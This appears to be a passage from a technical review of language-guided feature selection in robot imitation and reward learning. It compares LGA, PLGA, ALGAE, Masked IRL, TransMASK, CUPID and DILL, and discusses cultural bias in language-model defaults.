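In a footnote, Peng and colleagues warn that internet text is biased and doesn't represent the preferences of people worldwide. This matters less for LGA, because judgments such as whether an apple is a fruit depend little on who the user is. PLGA has GPT-4 infer what "the user" wants without any information about that user, so the result can only reflect what the model treats as typical.

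Research on personal advice suggests that this default leans towards Western views. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three leading models ten dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, on behalf of users from ten countries. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local answers to the World Values Survey, a large international poll. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85. For Japan, the advice was more group-oriented than the survey answers. The exact figures are uncertain because the survey questions only roughly match the dilemmas. For instance, attitudes to divorce stand in for views on arranged marriage.

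Adding the user's country to the prompt doesn't reliably correct this. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the same survey to four models and measured how far the models' answers were from each country's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.4, the initial distance was about 0.34. Mentioning the user's country reduced it by only 0.007, while asking the model to predict how someone from that country would answer reduced it by 0.073. PLGA's prompt already asks for a prediction, but it includes no information about the person to base the prediction on.

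Views on marriage are very different from preferences about drills on the floor, and nobody has shown that the same bias affects household preferences. But models do have default preferences about household situations. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten models used in robotics on thousands of household scenes in which different actions served different values. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers told them to prioritise a value that conflicted with their default choice, they picked a suitable action only 13 to 25% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. If the model in PLGA behaved like this, asking the person would be of little use, because the model would still select features according to its own default.

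Most of those ten models were small, and the strongest models now follow stated preferences much better. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models control a simulated household robot over a week. Six models averaged 87% on tasks that required remembering and applying what a particular resident had said earlier. They did worse when several people were involved. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, passed 77% of the episodes designed around conflicting wishes and differing knowledge. PLGA cannot handle such a household because it assumes that all the demonstrations come from one person with one preference. If one resident steers around the drill and another steps over the shirt, it attributes the difference to the objects, even if the two people have different habits.

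## What happens when the language model picks the wrong features?

An LM can leave out a feature the task needs or keep one it doesn't. In the earlier example, where LGA masks out the drill on the floor, the policy learns to swerve half a metre, midway between the two demonstrated paths. Its squared error stays at 0.25 however many such demonstrations it gets, which suggests to an engineer that something is missing. If the drill was there in every demonstration, the policy fits the data perfectly by always swerving, and the engineer gets no such warning.

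There is no warning when the language model includes a needless feature, because a policy that follows the wooden bowl instead of the heart fits the demonstrations perfectly. In the LGA paper, Peng and colleagues say only that needless features make learning less efficient, which slightly understates the problem.

One partial safeguard is to give the policy the original image along with the mask, as in the LGA-S variant. If the LM omits the drill, the policy can still detect it in the image. But the image also reintroduces the heart's colour, and nothing in the loss discourages the policy from using it. LGA-S performed well with new colours, but the team never deliberately removed a needed feature from the mask to test whether the policy could recover it from the original image.

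*ResCue* (Tang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar combination, adding features from a mask of the target to features from the full image. Across 15 simulated tasks, its policy succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the same type of policy without the mask. So a mask can help a lot even when the policy still sees the full image.

### Features that don't fit in a mask

LGA assumes that the relevant features are visible in a single scene, that software can segment them, and that words can describe them. Some ordinary requests strain these assumptions:

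- **Relative position.** For "pick up the mug to the left of the sink", the mask can show where the mugs and the sink are. But GPT-4 judges only types and colours, so it accepts every mug, and the policy has to learn "left of" from the demonstrations. Peng and colleagues name relative position as a difficulty and did not test it rigorously.
- **Speed.** Demonstrations can teach the robot how fast to carry soup, because its own speed is part of its actions. The speed of a ball rolling towards it is different, since one photograph doesn't show it.
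- **Distance from an obstacle.** If the mask contains both the cup and the laptop, the policy can learn how wide a gap to leave. From directly above, though, a cup just over the laptop looks much like one held far higher.

Giving the policy a series of past images to solve the speed problem often makes imitation worse, because it adds more coincidences to learn from. *BPP* (2026) describes a remedy similar to LGA. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, picks out the meaningful moments in the robot's history, and the policy receives those frames.

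### Adding the missing feature

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, present ALGAE, a method that checks whether the list of features can explain what the person did and prompts an LM for another feature if it can't. The features are numbers computed by code, such as the distance from the robot's hand to a laptop, so ALGAE can represent relative position and distance directly.

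ALGAE learns a reward function, which scores how good a behaviour is for the person, and the robot then plans the behaviour with the highest score. The score is a weighted sum:

$$R_\theta(\tau) = \theta^\top \phi(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the sequence of states the robot passes through, $\phi(\tau)$ contains the feature values added up along it, and $\theta$ contains the weights. To find the weights, ALGAE uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which works backwards from demonstrations to a reward. It assumes that people usually, but not always, choose high-scoring trajectories:

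$$p(\tau \mid \theta) \propto \exp\left(\theta^\top \phi(\tau)\right)$$

An invented example shows why a missing feature matters. A person guides a robot arm carrying coffee around a laptop, but the robot's only feature is the length of the route. The first score below gives length a weight of −1 per centimetre. The second also subtracts 50 if the route passes over the laptop.

| Route | Length | Score from length alone | Score with the laptop feature |
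|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 60 cm | −60 | −110 |
| Around the laptop (demonstrated) | 80 cm | −80 | −80 |
| Along the edge of the table | 120 cm | −120 | −120 |

No weight on length alone can make the demonstrated route the best. A negative weight favours the shortest route, a positive one favours the longest, and zero makes all three equal. ALGAE deals with this in a loop:

1. It fits the weights using the current features and plans the best trajectory under them.
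2. It compares this trajectory with the demonstration and stops if they are close enough.
3. Otherwise, GPT-4o receives both trajectories as coordinates, marked as correct and incorrect, with a description of the scene and the features already in use. It names one new feature that explains the difference.
4. GPT-4o writes code to compute that feature. ALGAE adds it to the list and returns to the first step.

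Unlike PLGA, this gives the language model information about how the person moved. But the loop never deletes features, so a badly chosen one stays on the list, and the method relies on the fitting to give it little weight.

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE in three small grid worlds and on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. Each scenario had one missing feature. After training, they moved either the goal or the relevant object, and scored the robot's new trajectory from 0 (the worst available) to 1 (the best). These are the average scores with a new goal, over five test scenes and three training runs:

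| Scenario | ALGAE | LM lists features, IRL sets weights | LM sets features and weights | Full state, no LM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: avoid the stove | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Grid: avoid lava | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Grid: go to water | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Arm: avoid the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Arm: stay close to the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
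| Arm: keep the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Arm: keep away from the person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Learning from the full state was no better than choosing a trajectory at random, which shows how little a robot can learn from a few demonstrations without some idea of which features matter. The LM alone did much better, but it tended to list many irrelevant features. Comparing those features with a demonstration helped most with the laptop. ALGAE didn't beat the LM-only reward on keeping away from the person, although Peng and colleagues write that it beat the other methods on every feature. ALGAE and the LM-only reward also tied on that feature, at 0.53, when the relevant object moved.

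In further simulations with two missing features, ALGAE's score rose as it found them one after the other. The team then gave Spot three demonstrations of each of three tasks: approaching a watering can, watering a plant from the right height, and carrying a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. ALGAE again outperformed the LM-only reward, by a wider margin than in simulation. In a cluttered room, the LM alone included the robot's position relative to every object among its features. For safety, the team restricted Spot to trajectories near known safe zones, so these tests don't show what a badly wrong reward would do.

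The stopping rule is the main weakness of these experiments. ALGAE decided whether the planned trajectory was close enough to the demonstration by measuring the difference with the true features, which it was supposed to discover. A robot in someone's home would not have those features. The competing methods had no equivalent help, so part of ALGAE's lead may come from using the true features to decide when to stop adding more. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead, but this would bring back some of the human work that LGA was meant to save. They also acknowledge that ALGAE only works when the LM's common sense matches what the person wants.

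The team didn't compare ALGAE with LGA. ALGAE requires more than LGA because it needs the coordinates of the relevant objects and a planner that can find the best trajectory. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) later took the idea further by having an LM write the entire reward function as code and using evolutionary search to improve it against expert demonstrations.

### Treating the language model's choice as advice

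Bobu's group at MIT took a different approach to the LM's mistakes. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, also learn a reward function, but from a state made up of 19 numbers, such as the position of the robot's hand and the position of a laptop. For each instruction, GPT-4o marks every number as relevant ($m^{(j)} = 1$) or irrelevant ($m^{(j)} = 0$). Instead of deleting the irrelevant numbers, the training adds a penalty for using them:

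$$\mathcal{L}_{mask} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s \in \tau}\sum_{j}\left(1 - m^{(j)}\right)\left|r_\theta(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r_\theta(s \mid \ell)\right|\right]$$

In this formula, $r_\theta(s \mid \ell)$ is the reward for state $s$ under instruction $\ell$, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with random noise added to its $j$-th number. If that number is supposed to be irrelevant, the noise shouldn't change the reward. The total loss is the usual IRL loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. If GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant but the person keeps steering around the laptop, the model can still learn to use the position despite the penalty.

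Hwang and colleagues compared this soft mask with a hard one that sets the irrelevant numbers to zero, as LGA does with pixels. A simulated arm delivered a mug under different preferences about five features, such as whether to stay close to the laptop, keep away from it or ignore it. They scored each method by how often its learned reward ranked the better of two trajectories higher. With perfect masks, both methods beat a model that received the instruction without any mask. With GPT-4o's masks, the hard version did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the soft version kept its advantage over the unmasked model. The unmasked model needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the soft version.

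The failure of the hard masks is the most direct evidence of the risk in LGA's design, although it concerns reward functions and lists of numbers rather than policies and images. The team suspects that the masks failed because they removed numbers that mattered. It can't confirm this from its accuracy figures, which come from simple instructions about a single feature. When those instructions were clear, GPT-4o kept every relevant number, but about 21% of what it kept was irrelevant.

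GPT-4o did worse with vague commands such as "Stay away", where 47% of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues then had GPT-5 compare the demonstration with the shortest path and rewrite the command, for example as "Stay away from the table". This reduced the irrelevant share to about 30%. GPT-4o also kept slightly fewer of the relevant numbers, 88% instead of 91%, though a difference that small could be noise.

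In tests on a real robot arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. Compared with the unmasked model, Masked IRL chose trajectories whose shortfall from the best available was 45% smaller, or 59% smaller when the masks were perfect. GPT-4o's mistakes therefore still made the trajectories worse. The team did not test LGA itself.

### Learning what matters without asking a language model

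Other researchers let the training process determine which features are relevant. The three methods below solve different parts of the problem, and none of their papers includes a comparison with LGA.

Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, let the policy learn its own mask. They multiply the state $s$ by a matrix $M$ and train the matrix and the policy together with the ordinary behavioural cloning loss:

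$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(s,a)\in D}\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_\psi(Ms) - a\rVert^2$$

The weights in each row of $M$ sum to one, so giving more weight to a distractor leaves less for the target. If a distractor's position varies while the person's actions stay the same, relying on it makes predictions worse, so training tends to push its weight towards zero. The mask can keep any number in the state, including one that nobody could describe to GPT-4.

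TransMASK needs a state in which relevant and irrelevant features are already separate. Parekh and colleagues approximate this with boxes drawn around the objects, so the method still depends on segmentation. They tested it on tasks such as picking up a block among distractors, then changed the table and, in simulation, the lighting. TransMASK generally held up better than the alternatives, even though two of them were trained in both settings. But every method lost at least 45% of its performance in the changed simulated scenes. The size of TransMASK's advantage is unclear because Parekh and colleagues report at least 30% in their abstract and about 9% in their introduction.

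This method would fail on the ten red hearts. If the bowl always stands in the same place relative to the heart, both positions predict the person's actions equally well, so the loss does not favor the heart. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that such coincidences in small datasets can produce wrong masks. An LM can rule out the bowl from the words "pick up the heart", without any demonstrations.

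Another option is to change the data. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, run a trained policy several times and estimate how much each demonstration contributed to its successes and failures:

$$\text{score}(\xi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \, I_i(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a demonstration, $n$ is the number of test runs, and $R_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeded and −1 if it failed. The term $I_i(\xi)$ estimates how much more likely the policy would be to take the actions in run $i$ if training gave more weight to $\xi$. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed runs therefore gets a low score. Cupid removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations, or selects the most useful new ones from a larger pool.

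*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a test in which a robot had to take a book from a shelf. It was supposed to pull the book out horizontally unless another book lay on top, in which case it was supposed to pull vertically. In the training data, horizontal pulls usually occurred against a white background. In 25 test runs, all with a white background, the original policy often pulled horizontally when it should have pulled vertically, and it succeeded 44% of the time. After a method called Cupid rebalanced the training data, success rose to 84%. A competing method that looked for differences between successful and failed runs attributed the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

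Cupid works without a name for the misleading feature or an image segmenter, but it requires the robot to attempt the task, about 25 times in these real-world tests. The data must also contain exceptions to the coincidence. Removing some of the ten red hearts wouldn't help, because the rest would still be red.

Much larger training sets haven't eliminated the problem. Vision-language-action models are large models that map images and instructions to robot actions, and *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes their robustness to visual changes as unresolved. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (September 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained a model on two groups of tasks, filming one group from the left and the other from the right. When they swapped the camera positions, the model never completed the task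 it was told to do. In 73% of cases, it performed a task from the group filmed from that position during training.

DILL changes the model's internal representation of the scene. It trains an encoder to represent a recording similarly before and after changes that shouldn't affect the task, such as a new viewpoint or background. The robot model then learns to predict this representation for the next few moments and uses the prediction to choose its actions. With the cameras swapped, DILL completed the right task 58% of the time and did the wrong one 5% of the time. On a real robot, a similar test with swapped colours and viewpoints raised success from 30% to 80%. A simpler version that didn't predict the future reached 83%, so the improvement there didn't come from the prediction.

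On a broader simulated benchmark, DILL averaged 69% under visual changes, compared with 58% for the strongest competitor, OpenVLA-OFT. Most of that lead came from camera changes and image noise. OpenVLA-OFT did better with new lighting and backgrounds, and in unchanged scenes, where it scored 95% to DILL's 82%.

DILL's encoder trained on more than 157,000 recordings, while LGA is designed for a handful. Researchers also still have to choose which alterations DILL's encoder should ignore. Kim and colleagues point out that a background pattern can be a distraction in one task and important in another, so ignoring it everywhere can remove useful information. LGA chooses again for each instruction, so it can ignore colour for "pick up the heart" and use it for "pick up the red heart".
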